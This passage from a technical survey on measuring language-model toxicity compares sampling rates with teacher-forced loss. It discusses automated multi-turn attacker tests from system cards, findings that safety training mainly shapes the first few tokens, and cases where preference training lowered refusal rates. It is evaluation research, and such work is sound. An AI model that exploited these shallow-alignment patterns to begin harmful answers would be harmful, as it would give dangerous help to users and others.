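Developers of chat models also score what their models write, but they test with conversations instead of half-sentences and look for many kinds of harm besides rudeness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report published with the model, describes tests based on difficult conversations from real use. The main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. The probability of a reference text would be a poor measure in the tests that involve software tools, because the harm may lie in what the model does.

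OpenAI chose conversations that its models handled badly, because newer models were passing nearly all of its earlier tests. It warns that the error rates therefore don't represent average use. The tests can be used to compare how safe models are on hard cases, but not to estimate how often users will receive harmful text. OpenAI also runs its main tests without the finished product's additional safeguards. This isolates the model's own behaviour, but departs from the principle of testing a model under the settings in which it will run. OpenAI partly compensates by monitoring the model after release.

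One of its tests works much like "at least one in 25". An automated attacker converses with the model, adapts to its answers and tries to obtain harmful help. The model passes only if it resists all *n* attempts the attacker is allowed. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the model would pass a 100-attempt test only 37 per cent of the time. This is the right calculation for a determined attacker, who needs only one success, whereas an average over attempts would look reassuring.

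Anthropic reports similar tests of its Claude models. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76 per cent (± 0.29 points) of requests that clearly violated the company's rules. The rate was 99.06 per cent with extended reasoning and 98.45 per cent without it, though the margins of the two figures overlap. Like OpenAI, Anthropic also tests whether the model refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect safety score.

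### Dependence on judge, settings and sample size

A toxicity rate depends on the judge as well as the model. *RealToxicityPrompts* relied on Perspective, an online service, and *TriEval* (2026) criticises this because the service can change between versions, which makes results hard to reproduce. *TriEval* uses a language model as the judge instead. That solves the problem only if researchers keep a fixed copy of the judge, since a language model behind an online service can also change or disappear. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to use it to compare a new model with the GPT-2 Small result above.

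If researchers use the same classifier to build an edit and to test it, the edit may score well because of the classifier's mistakes. Singh and colleagues used one classifier to find toxic directions and another to score the results. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues did not train their model against Perspective.

Human raters can check the classifier, but usually only on a small scale. Wang and colleagues had two people rate 60 outputs without knowing which method had produced them. The raters agreed on toxicity 87 per cent of the time, and their average toxicity rating was 0.240 for the original model and 0.184 for the edited one. Even if they rated 60 outputs from each model, that is a difference of only three or four outputs, which could easily be chance. The ratings agree with the classifier about which model is less toxic, but they add little evidence.

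The test's settings matter as much as the judge. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) tests reasoning models on about 1,200 toxic prompts under three system prompts. One asks the model to continue the text, another tells it to write toxic and violent content, and the last forbids toxic content even if the user asks for it. A toxicity rate measured under one system prompt can't be assumed to hold under the other two. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through its programming interface without a system prompt. In September, Anthropic found that these instructions also helped Claude Mythos 5.1. Developers who build products on such a model may leave the instructions out, and a test on the website would then make their product look safer than it is.

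Finally, comparing two models takes many more samples than finding out that one of them sometimes produces toxic text. Suppose an edit cuts the toxicity rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs about 4,700 independent outputs from each model. Ten outputs from the same prompt provide less information than ten independent ones, because some prompts lead to toxic text much more often than others.

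## Whether a few reference texts can stand for all toxic outputs

Comparing two models by sampling can take thousands of outputs from each, so researchers would save a lot of work if the loss on a few hundred references could stand in for the toxicity rate. Write *T* for the set of all continuations of a prompt that a classifier would flag, and *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ for the references that a researcher has picked from it. The toxicity rate *R* and the mean loss *L* are then

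$$R = \sum_{y \in T} p(y \mid x), \qquad L = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p(y_i \mid x).$$

The rate adds up probabilities over every toxic continuation, while the loss averages logarithms over a few of them. (This *L* averages the total loss of each reference, not the loss per token, but the two are the same for the one-token insults below.)

### An edit that swaps one insult for another

Suppose a model responds to a prompt with one of two insults, each with a probability of 0.35, and otherwise writes something harmless. An edit changes the two probabilities to 0.0001 and 0.6999. The table shows what a researcher would find with different reference texts.

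| References | Mean loss, original | Mean loss, edited |
|---|---|---|
| First insult only | 1.05 | 9.21 |
| Second insult only | 1.05 | 0.36 |
| Both insults | 1.05 | 4.78 |

The probabilities of the two insults still add up to 0.70, so 70 per cent of the model's outputs are insults, as before. Yet with both insults as references, the loss rises by 3.73 nats, which could be mistaken for strong suppression. Incomplete references can't explain this mismatch, because the references include every toxic output in this example.

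This happens because loss is the negative logarithm of probability. It grows without limit as a reference's probability approaches zero, but it can fall only to zero as a reference becomes more likely. Here the first insult's loss rises by 8.16 nats and the second's falls by 0.69. The mean loss therefore depends mostly on the references that an edit makes least likely.

In mathematical terms, *e* to the power of −*L* is the geometric mean of the reference probabilities, which is never larger than their ordinary mean. It follows that

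$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} p(y_i \mid x) \ge k\,e^{-L}.$$

For the edited model, this puts the total probability of the two insults at 0.017 or more, which is correct but too far below the actual total of 0.70 to be much use. The mean loss sets no useful upper limit when there are two or more references, because one can have a probability close to 1 while the others have probabilities low enough to keep the mean loss high.

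The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a second edit moved the probabilities from 0.0001 and 0.6999 to 0.2 each, the mean loss would fall from 4.78 to 1.61 nats, even though the toxicity rate also fell, from 70 to 40 per cent.

Real references usually follow many different prompts, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose there are 100 prompts, each with one reference that the model gives a probability of 0.35. If an edit cuts ten of these probabilities to one in a billion and leaves the other 90 unchanged, the mean loss rises from 1.05 to 3.02 nats, while the average probability falls only from 0.35 to 0.315. Researchers can avoid this problem by averaging the probabilities instead of their logarithms, but they would still learn nothing about toxic outputs that aren't among the references.

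### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so whatever the references lose, other outputs gain. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on making models forget specific information, works through the simplest case. If training lowers the logit of one token *t* and leaves the other logits alone, the other tokens keep their ratios to one another. As the probability of *t* approaches zero, the probability of any other token *s* rises from *p*ₛ to

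$$\frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}.$$

If *s* is a synonym of *t*, the model stops using one word and expresses the same idea with the other.

This proportional sharing can't increase the toxicity rate, because harmless tokens receive their share too. But training by gradient steps doesn't share the probability proportionally. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, analyse the effect of a training step that raises the loss on token *t*. If the logits could move freely, a step of size η would change them by

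$$\Delta z_t = -\eta\,(1 - p_t), \qquad \Delta z_v = \eta\,p_v \quad \text{for every other token } v.$$

Each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternatives gain the most. Li, Wang and colleagues call this the squeezing effect, a term from Ren and Sutherland's work on fine-tuning.

In the following example, "idiot" is the only reference. The second row shows the result of redistributing the probability "idiot" loses proportionally, and the third shows the result of applying the formula above with a single large step of η = 3.

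| | idiot | fool | genius | friend | Both insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Proportional sharing | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| One gradient step | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

The loss on "idiot" rises from 1.20 to 3.93 nats in both cases. Proportional sharing makes the model somewhat less toxic, but the gradient step makes it slightly more toxic because "fool" was the likeliest alternative.

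In a real model the logits can't change independently, because they all depend on the same weights, and this can help a researcher. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others, finds that a penalty on a token also lowers that token's probability in other texts where the model's internal state is similar. In a test on 40 maths questions, one training step usually raised the probability of correct answers more when it did not penalise incorrect answers, which often contain some of the same steps. A penalty on "idiot" after one prompt should therefore make "idiot" less likely after similar prompts, even while "fool" becomes more likely after the original prompt.

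The lost probability doesn't always go to a near-synonym either. In *ReLearn* (2025), when Llama 2 had several likely next tokens, suppressing the top one made the runner-up the most likely, and further suppression spread the probability over random tokens. When Gemma had only one likely token, suppressing it moved the probability straight to random tokens. Insults probably resemble the Llama case more often, since a sentence that invites one insult usually invites several.

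When training makes some texts less probable, the probability sometimes moves to worse ones. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. This can happen even while both probabilities fall. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Razin and colleagues call such a shift catastrophic, and call a shift benign if the answers that gain are as good as the preferred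 one. The loss on the training answers isn't enough to tell which kind of shift has happened.

### A word filter with infinite loss

The filter that Gehman and colleagues used to stop GPT-2 from writing listed swearwords shows how much the two measures can differ for toxicity itself. A banned word may consist of several tokens, so at each step the filter set the logit of any token that would complete a banned word to minus infinity. The remaining tokens then shared its probability in proportion to their own.

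Gehman and colleagues didn't measure loss on toxic references, but by the definition of loss, a single reference with a banned word would make the mean loss of the whole set infinite, which is the best score any edit could get on that measure.

The outputs changed much less. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 outputs was toxic. It also includes vocabulary shifting, a milder method that adds a finite amount to each token's logit according to how strongly the token is associated with non-toxic text.

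| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 with word filter | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 with vocabulary shifting | 0.80 | 0.39 |

The chance of at least one toxic output in 25 changes little once it is high, so these figures understate the filter's effect. But by a rough conversion, the share of individual outputs that are toxic still falls only from 8.1 to 6.4 per cent on toxic prompts, or by about a fifth. Even that may overstate the filter's effect, since Gehman and colleagues note that toxicity detectors rely too heavily on swearwords.

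Vocabulary shifting did slightly better than the filter on this measure. But a ranking by toxic loss would put the filter first, because the filter makes that loss infinite, while vocabulary shifting leaves it finite on every reference.

A word filter is an extreme case, since fine-tuning and steering can affect many insults at once. But an edit that mainly suppresses the most conspicuous words in its training data would have a similar, smaller effect. References containing those words would become very unlikely and raise the mean loss, while the model would still produce insults that use ordinary words.

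### Unlearned answers that return in other words

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a model, shows in more detail how training moves probability. Li, Wang and colleagues tested two common methods on Llama 3.2 1B with TOFU, a set of questions about the private details of fictitious people. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to raise the loss on answers the model should forget. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a variant that makes smaller changes for answers whose probability has already fallen a long way.

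One question asks which language a writer named Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes her books in. After NPO, the probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, a rise in loss of 2.8 nats, and its word overlap with the model's actual answer had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20. But the edited model still replied "She mainly writes in English", the fact it was supposed to forget. On another question, gradient ascent left the model repeating the word "always". Overlap and probability were both zero, which is a perfect score on both measures even though the model was broken.

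To find out whether the first case was typical, Li, Wang and colleagues collected many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability into the top 20 per cent, the middle 40 per cent and the bottom 40 per cent. A language model judge rated how close each group was in meaning to the original answers, and the most probable group was closest. The model's answers after NPO were almost as close, and much closer than those of a model retrained without the facts.

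They then tracked the probability of each group during unlearning. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the most likely alternatives at first gained probability as the target answers lost it. Their probability stayed high under NPO but later fell under gradient ascent, because its steps were so large that they damaged the whole model. This is direct evidence that the squeezing effect applies to whole answers, whereas the softmax argument covers only single tokens.

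Their remedy is to suppress the model's own likely outputs along with the target, and they test two versions. The first takes the model's most probable next tokens at each step, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and directs a fraction λ of the penalty at them. The logit of an alternative *v* with rescaled probability *q*ᵥ then changes by η(*p*ᵥ − λ*q*ᵥ) instead of η*p*ᵥ, so it rises less and may fall. The second version samples complete answers from the model and adds them to the texts to forget.

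With both versions, the target answers and their most likely alternatives lost probability together throughout training. On a combined score for forgetting and general ability, the version that samples complete answers scored 0.64 on Llama 3.1 8B when the model had to forget 10 per cent of the data, compared with 0.63 for NPO and 0.65 for a model retrained without that data. When the model had to forget 1 per cent, the scores were 0.49, 0.44 and 0.62. The remedy helps, but it falls well short of retraining in the 1 per cent case.

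These experiments concern private facts, not toxicity. A question about a fact asks for it directly, so most of the likely alternatives to the original answer will also contain the fact. A prompt that can lead to an insult usually has harmless continuations too, and some of the probability removed from the insult will go to them. But there are far more ways to insult a person than to say that she writes in English, so a fixed set of references will cover a smaller share of them.

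### Estimating the new toxicity rate from old outputs

Defenders of teacher forcing have a good reply to all this. Researchers can take their references from the original model's own outputs and average the changes in probability, not the changes in loss. Write *p*₀ for the original model's probabilities and *p*₁ for the edited model's, and let *h*(*y*) be 1 if an output is toxic and 0 if it isn't. The edited model's toxicity rate is

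$$R_1 = \sum_y p_1(y \mid x)\,h(y) = \sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_1(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\,h(y).$$

The second sum multiplies and divides each term by the same number, so it has the same value. But it is also an average over outputs drawn from the original model. A researcher can therefore draw *m* outputs from that model and estimate

$$\hat{R}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{p_1(y_i \mid x)}{p_0(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i).$$

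Statisticians call this importance sampling. The estimate is unbiased if the original model gives some probability to every toxic output the edited model can produce. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so plain sampling from the original model at temperature 1 meets this condition, but top-p sampling may not.

Dividing by the original toxicity rate *R*₀ shows that *R*₁/*R*₀ is the average probability ratio over the original model's toxic outputs. In the two-insult example, the original model produces both insults equally often, and their ratios are 0.0003 and 2.0. The average is 1, so the estimator correctly gives no change. The rise in loss on the same outputs is the average negative logarithm of the ratios, or 3.73 nats, which would suggest that insults had become 42 times rarer. When the references are the original model's own toxic outputs, a rise in total loss can exaggerate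 the fall in toxicity but never understate it.

The rule doesn't work with references written by people, such as forum posts, because nobody knows how often the original model would have produced them. A classifier or a person also has to label the sampled outputs, but the same labels can be reused for any number of edits. Testing each edit requires one forward pass per toxic output.

Angell and colleagues use the same estimator to measure rare harmful answers, with a deliberately unsafe model in place of the original and the safe model in place of the edited one. This is the favourable direction because the unsafe model, which supplies the outputs, often produces harmful text. Their estimates from 1,000 weighted outputs per request mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary outputs. However, they left out requests for which the ordinary outputs contained nothing harmful, so the comparison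 doesn't test the rarest cases.

### When the old outputs miss the new insults

The estimator is right on average over many repetitions, but it fails in any single one if the edited model is toxic in ways that the original rarely was. Suppose an edit raises the probability of some insult from one in a million to 10 per cent. The insult has about a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in 1,000 outputs from the original model. The researcher will therefore almost always miss it and underestimate the toxicity rate by 10 percentage points. If it does appear once, its ratio is 100,000, and it adds 100 to an estimate that should lie between 0 and 1.

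The variance of the estimate shows the same problem:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}_1) = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{y \in T} \frac{p_1(y \mid x)^2}{p_0(y \mid x)} - R_1^2\right).$$

The fraction becomes very large when a toxic output is common in the edited model and rare in the original. Estimating the edited model's probability of producing this insult with a standard error of 1 percentage point would take about 100 million outputs from the original model, but only 900 from the edited one.

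Parulekar and Liu (2026) describe a related failure in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They tested methods that search for rare inputs on which a small model produces a chosen token, then weight those inputs by their probability. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds nothing, so the estimate is zero. The true probability in their setting is known to be tiny, but after an edit, the estimate could be zero even if the toxicity rate were 10 per cent.

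Long outputs make the estimate less reliable even without new insults, because the ratio for a whole output is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the edit changes each token's log-probability by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, the ratios for 100-token outputs vary so much that 1,000 outputs are only as informative as about 18 equally weighted ones. With 20-token outputs, they are as informative as about 450. Angell and colleagues faced this trade-off when they chose their unsafe model. Stronger steering produced more harmful answers but also moved the model further from the safe one, which increased the variance, so they searched for the settings that gave the most reliable estimates. A researcher judging an edit can't make this choice, because the original and edited models are already fixed.

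An easy check is to average the probability ratios over all sampled outputs, including harmless ones. The average should be about 1. If it is 0.9, the sample may have missed outputs that make up 10 per cent of what the edited model writes, and all of those could be toxic.

A more thorough solution is to draw half of the outputs from each model and divide *p*₁ by the average of *p*₀ and *p*₁. No ratio can then exceed 2, and about 50 of 1,000 outputs would contain the new insult. Angell and colleagues similarly blend the two models' next-token probabilities. But someone has to judge whether the outputs drawn from the edited model are toxic, so the researcher is still running a sampling test.

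## What an average over tokens hides

Toxic loss could mislead even if the reference texts represented every kind of toxic text in the right proportions, because researchers usually report it as an average over tokens. Whether a model insults someone can depend on a few words near the start of its reply, but the average gives those words no more weight than any others.

### Toxic text that is rarer but worded the same

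Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, describe a model with a good loss and terrible output. They write about image models and credit the argument to van den Oord and Dambre, but it holds for any model that assigns probabilities. Take a good model *p* and a bad model *q* that produces only noise, and build a third that uses *p* 1 per cent of the time and *q* otherwise. Of every 100 images it produces, 99 are noise. Yet it gives any real image *y* at least a hundredth of the probability that *p* does, so

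$$-\ln\left[0.01\,p(y) + 0.99\,q(y)\right] \le -\ln p(y) + \ln 100.$$

The total loss is at most ln 100 (4.61 nats) worse than the good model's, however large the image. Even for 32-by-32-pixel images, the total losses of different models can differ by thousands of nats, so nobody would notice another 4.61.

The same arithmetic applies to toxicity. Suppose that a model enters a toxic mode with probability *w*, where it writes passage *y* with probability *t*(*y*), and otherwise replies in an ordinary mode, where the probability is *b*(*y*). Then

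$$p(y) = w\,t(y) + (1-w)\,b(y).$$

Suppose all the toxic text comes from the toxic mode, and an edit cuts *w* from 10 to 0.1 per cent and changes nothing else. The toxicity rate then falls by 99 per cent. Each toxic passage becomes 100 times less likely, so its total loss rises by 4.61 nats. That is 0.23 nats per token over 20 tokens, but only 0.046 over 100. The smaller increase raises perplexity by less than 5 per cent, which Fereidouni and colleagues would accept as a side effect on ordinary text.

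It is just as easy to make the opposite error and take a higher loss as evidence that the model is less toxic. Suppose another edit leaves *w* unchanged but changes the wording of the toxic mode, so that each token of the reference becomes about 40 per cent less likely and other insulting words take its place. The loss rises by 0.5 nats per token, or 10 nats over 20 tokens. The passage is now about 22,000 times less likely, but the model is as toxic as before.

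| Edit | Passage length | Rise per token | Rise in total | Passage rarer by a factor of | Toxicity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic mode 100 times rarer | 20 tokens | 0.23 | 4.61 | 100 | falls by 99% |
| Toxic mode 100 times rarer | 100 tokens | 0.046 | 4.61 | 100 | falls by 99% |
| Toxic mode reworded | 20 tokens | 0.5 | 10 | 22,000 | unchanged |

A researcher who ranked these edits by toxic loss would choose the useless one.

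### When the test supplies the toxic opening

Under teacher forcing, the model is given the opening of the toxic passage and doesn't have to produce it. If an edit only makes the toxic mode rarer, loss rises almost entirely on the first few words that distinguish a toxic reply from an ordinary one. After those words, the edited model predicts the rest of the passage much as the original did. By the chain rule, the later losses are still correct for this passage, but they are measured in contexts that the edited model reaches 100 times less often than the original.

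Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a similar pattern in chat models. They compared the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the versions trained to refuse harmful requests. They used 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused such requests. At each token of the answer they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token distributions,

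$$D = \sum_v p_1(v)\,\ln\frac{p_1(v)}{p_0(v)},$$

where *p*₁ belongs to the safety-trained model and *p*₀ to the base model. It is zero when the distributions are identical. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so safety training had mainly changed how the models begin. The beginning matters a great deal: when Qi and colleagues made the base Llama 2 start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent.

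Other training methods can have effects that last further into the response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes one for reasoning models that keeps the divergence from the base model high throughout the response on safety data, but low on general data.

A prompt that is already toxic hides the first decision altogether. If *c* is the toxic text in the prompt, the probability *w*₍c₎ that the model is in its toxic mode after reading it follows from Bayes' rule:

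$$\frac{w_c}{1-w_c} = \frac{w}{1-w} \times \frac{t(c)}{b(c)}.$$

Theis and colleagues use an equivalent formula to show that their noisy mixture would still fill in the missing part of a real image well. For toxicity, suppose the prompt *c* is 100,000 times more likely in the toxic mode than in the ordinary one. Given *c*, the probability of being in the toxic mode is 99.99 per cent for the original model, with *w* at 10 per cent, and still 99.0 per cent for the edited model, with *w* at 0.1 per cent. The total loss on the rest of the passage rises by only 0.01 nats. Sampling from this prompt would not reveal the improvement either, so both tests need some non-toxic prompts.

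Another problem is that the text that originally followed a toxic prompt in RealToxicityPrompts, about 12 tokens on average, is often harmless. Gehman and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation (−0.08) between the toxicity of the two halves of their sentences, which means that the toxicity is usually in only one half. Researchers can learn little about toxicity from loss on these continuations unless they first select the toxic ones.

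### Exposure bias

Teacher forcing also raises a worry about training, because a model trained to continue text that people wrote has to continue its own text when it generates. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. They fear that one odd word puts the model in an unfamiliar context, where it is more likely to produce another, so that errors build up.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured this build-up in a small version of GPT-2. Their standard of correct prediction was a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia. Let ε be the model's average divergence from this standard, per token, in contexts written by people. Over *T* generated tokens, the total error is *T*ε if errors don't build up and *T*²ε in the worst case. They gave the model 20,000 openings from Wikipedia and let it write passages of up to 512 tokens, including the opening. The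 total error exceeded *T*ε by only 39 per cent with sampling at temperature 1 and 61 per cent with greedy decoding, whereas the worst case would be hundreds of times *T*ε, though they describe the growth as nearly quadratic. Their argument that perplexity can't reveal the build-up is stronger, since perplexity depends only on errors in human-written contexts.

An earlier study, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), found even less of a problem. In it, a model continued either its own text or real text from Wikipedia. If the model's own text were making its continuations worse, real text should produce much better ones. But real text improved scores on five measures of quality and diversity by less than 1 per cent, and the advantage barely grew as the given text lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. The model even recovered when given real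 text with its words shuffled.

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) argues that exposure bias is a failure to generalise by some measure other than likelihood, and that researchers usually don't say which measure they mean. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's next-token distributions in contexts written by the model itself and in contexts written by its larger teacher models, and takes the divergence as evidence of exposure bias. But different contexts call for different predictions, so divergence alone doesn't show that the model is making more errors.

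Even if exposure bias in training is small, toxic loss measures the edited model only on contexts from the reference texts. The model may reach different contexts in its own replies.

### Training on the model's own text

In 2022, researchers at NVIDIA and several universities tried to use this idea to make models less toxic. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, called their method SGEAT, for self-generation enabled domain-adaptive training. It has four steps:

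1. Construct prompts that tend to lead to harmless text. In the most effective version, these are the first halves of the least toxic documents that the model wrote without a prompt.
2. Have the model write 100,000 documents.
3. Score them with Perspective and keep the less toxic half.
4. Fine-tune the model on those 50,000 documents.

They compared this with fine-tuning on 150,000 of the least toxic documents from the web, as Gehman and colleagues had done. The table gives results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 outputs was toxic, and perplexity is measured on ordinary text.

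| Model | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59% | 90% | 51% | 10.18 |
| Fine-tuned on web text | 43% | 79% | 33% | 10.40 |
| Fine-tuned on its own text (SGEAT) | 37% | 77% | 26% | 11.19 |
| Original with banned words | 56% | 86% | 47% | infinite |

SGEAT reduced toxicity more than training on web text did, with a third as many documents. Human raters ranked the models in the same order but saw a smaller gap. Their average score for the most toxic of 25 outputs was 0.44 for the original model, 0.38 after training on web text and 0.36 after SGEAT.

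By the rough conversion to single outputs, SGEAT cut the share of toxic outputs from 8.8 to 5.7 per cent after toxic prompts and from 2.8 to 1.2 per cent after non-toxic ones. The relative fall was larger after non-toxic prompts, as one would expect if the training mainly made the model less likely to begin toxic text.

Wang, Ping and colleagues suggest that SGEAT works well because a model's own text covers what it is likely to write and training on that text reduces exposure bias. Their evidence for reduced exposure bias is weak. In the most direct test, they trained a model with 126 million parameters on different texts. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.56 to 0.44 with web text, to 0.41 with text from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and to 0.39 with its own. Another model's text therefore gave 0.03 of the 0.05 advantage over web text. The remaining 0.02 might reflect exposure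 bias, but it could also come from other differences between the two sets of generated text.

The study also shows how an average over ordinary text can hide what happens to the toxic part of it. Toxic documents explain very little of the overall rise in perplexity after SGEAT. Wang, Ping and colleagues attributed part of the rise to toxic text, citing an increase of 1.01 on the full set but only 0.91 on the least toxic tenth. However, that tenth started with a lower perplexity, and loss rose almost equally, by 0.095 nats per token on the full set and 0.093 on the least toxic tenth.

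In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) have since applied the idea to models that reason before they answer. They give a model harmful requests along with an instruction to refuse, then train it on those of its own responses that a safety classifier accepts. For Qwen3-0.6B, this lowered the average of three harmful-response rates and one rate of needless refusals from 48.2 to 29.7 per cent. Training on a larger model's answers lowered it only to 45.3 per cent and damaged the smaller model's reasoning more. Lee and colleagues attribute the benefit for reasoning to the smaller change in the model's distribution, not to exposure bias.

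Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, note that these responses are still fixed before training starts. Their method has the model write new responses throughout training and, at each token, moves its next-token distribution towards that of a frozen copy with a safety instruction in its prompt. Across five models, the harmful-response rate averaged 12.5 per cent, compared with 17.2 per cent for ThinkSafe, although the largest Qwen3 model did slightly worse. This is better evidence that it matters whose text a model learns to continue. But the new method also changes what the model learns at each token, so the contexts may explain only part of the gain.

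### Loss by passage, position and word

Besides an average, researchers who use teacher forcing can report the total loss for each passage, the loss at each position, and the loss on toxic words separately from the loss on the neutral words around them.

If a model enters a toxic mode less often, whole-passage loss shows this equally clearly in short and long passages. But small per-token changes add up over a long passage. SGEAT's rise of 0.095 nats per token on ordinary text would make a typical 100-token passage about 13,000 times less likely, even though the model did as well as before on standard tasks. Researchers therefore need to compare toxic passages with ordinary ones of the same length. Whole-passage loss also can't show whether the model has replaced the reference passage with other insults.

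**Loss by position** helps distinguish the two edits in the first table. An edit that makes the toxic mode rarer raises the loss near the start of the passage, while one that rewords it raises the loss throughout. Loss by position also indicates whether an edit would still have an effect after a user supplied a toxic opening. However, a large rise at the start may only mean that the edited model begins its insults differently from the references. Some insults also follow a long neutral opening, so counting positions from the first toxic word may be more informative than counting from the start of the text.

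**Loss on toxic words** keeps the neutral words from diluting the result. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, use a collection of toxic news comments in which people marked the toxic words. On average these make up 13.2 per cent of a comment's text. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) gives the average comment in this collection as 35 words long and the average toxic span, an unbroken run of marked words, as just over two. If 13.2 per cent of the tokens are toxic, the average loss is

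$$L = 0.132\,L_{\text{toxic words}} + 0.868\,L_{\text{neutral words}}.$$

The average loss would rise by 0.26 nats if the loss rose by 2 nats on the toxic words alone or by 0.3 nats on the neutral words alone. The second rise might only mean that the edited model has become worse at predicting ordinary language.

Toxicity doesn't always come from particular words, though. In the same collection, 6.1 per cent of the toxic training comments and 19.7 per cent of the test comments have no marked words, either because the annotators disagreed or because the comment is offensive only as a whole. Wang, Ping and colleagues give the example "poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses".

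The words that determine whether an answer is harmful also aren't always toxic. Fu and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B answer 500 harmful requests, then measured how much a safety instruction would have changed its prediction at each token. The effect peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was especially large at harmless words that begin a harmful answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", so a measure restricted to toxic words would leave these out.

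Marking toxic words automatically is also unreliable. Schouten and colleagues scored several methods against the human annotations, with 100 as a perfect match. A language model trained on similar comments scored 64. When they trained it on social media posts instead, it scored at most 28, lower than the 46 scored by a ready-made list of offensive words. For references from a new source, such as a web forum, researchers would do better to mark the words by hand.

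Combining these figures into a new average that gives more weight to the important tokens can make the measure worse. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested a version of perplexity that gives extra weight to later tokens, in a comparison of ways for a model to write out its reasoning. The weighted version had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 at two settings, compared with 0.82 for plain perplexity. The weights came from work on much longer texts, which may be why they didn't help. Toxic passages also vary in length and in where the insult comes, so weights that suit one set of references may not suit another.

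## What a change in overall confidence does to each measure

Even with better weights, toxic loss would depend on the model's overall confidence. An edit can make a model more or less confident about every next token, toxic or harmless, and this alone changes both the loss and the toxicity rate. The two measures can then support opposite conclusions, because the toxic references can become less likely while the model writes more insults.

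### Scaling every logit at once

The simplest change in confidence multiplies every logit by the same number *b*. This is the same as sampling at temperature *T* = 1/*b*, so a model whose logits an edit has doubled behaves at temperature 1 exactly as the original did at temperature 0.5. Write *z*ᵥ for the original logit of token *v* and *r* for the reference token. The loss on *r* is then

$$L(b) = -b\,z_r + \ln \sum_v e^{b z_v}.$$

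Differentiating the sum gives the average of all the logits, weighted by the model's probabilities at that value of *b*. With $\bar z$ for this average,

$$\frac{dL}{db} = \bar z - z_r.$$

Sharpening the distribution (raising *b*) raises the loss on the reference token if its logit is below the average and lowers the loss if its logit is above the average. Flattening does the opposite, so it raises the loss on tokens to which the model gives high probability and lowers it on tokens to which the model gives low probability. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, derives the same expression with *T* in place of *b*.

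Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, put the result in a more practical form. A token's loss is −*bz*ᵥ plus a term that is the same for every token. The average loss over tokens drawn from the model's own distribution is its entropy *H*, so subtracting one from the other removes the common term:

$$\frac{dL}{db} = \frac{1}{b}\,(L - H).$$

Researchers can calculate both quantities from the probabilities that teacher forcing already produces. Here, a token is surprising if its loss is greater than the entropy at that position, meaning its probability is below *e*⁻ᴴ.

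The toxicity rate follows a different rule. For a single next token, let *R* be the total probability of all toxic tokens and $\bar z_{\text{toxic}}$ their average logit, again weighted by probability. Differentiating *R* gives

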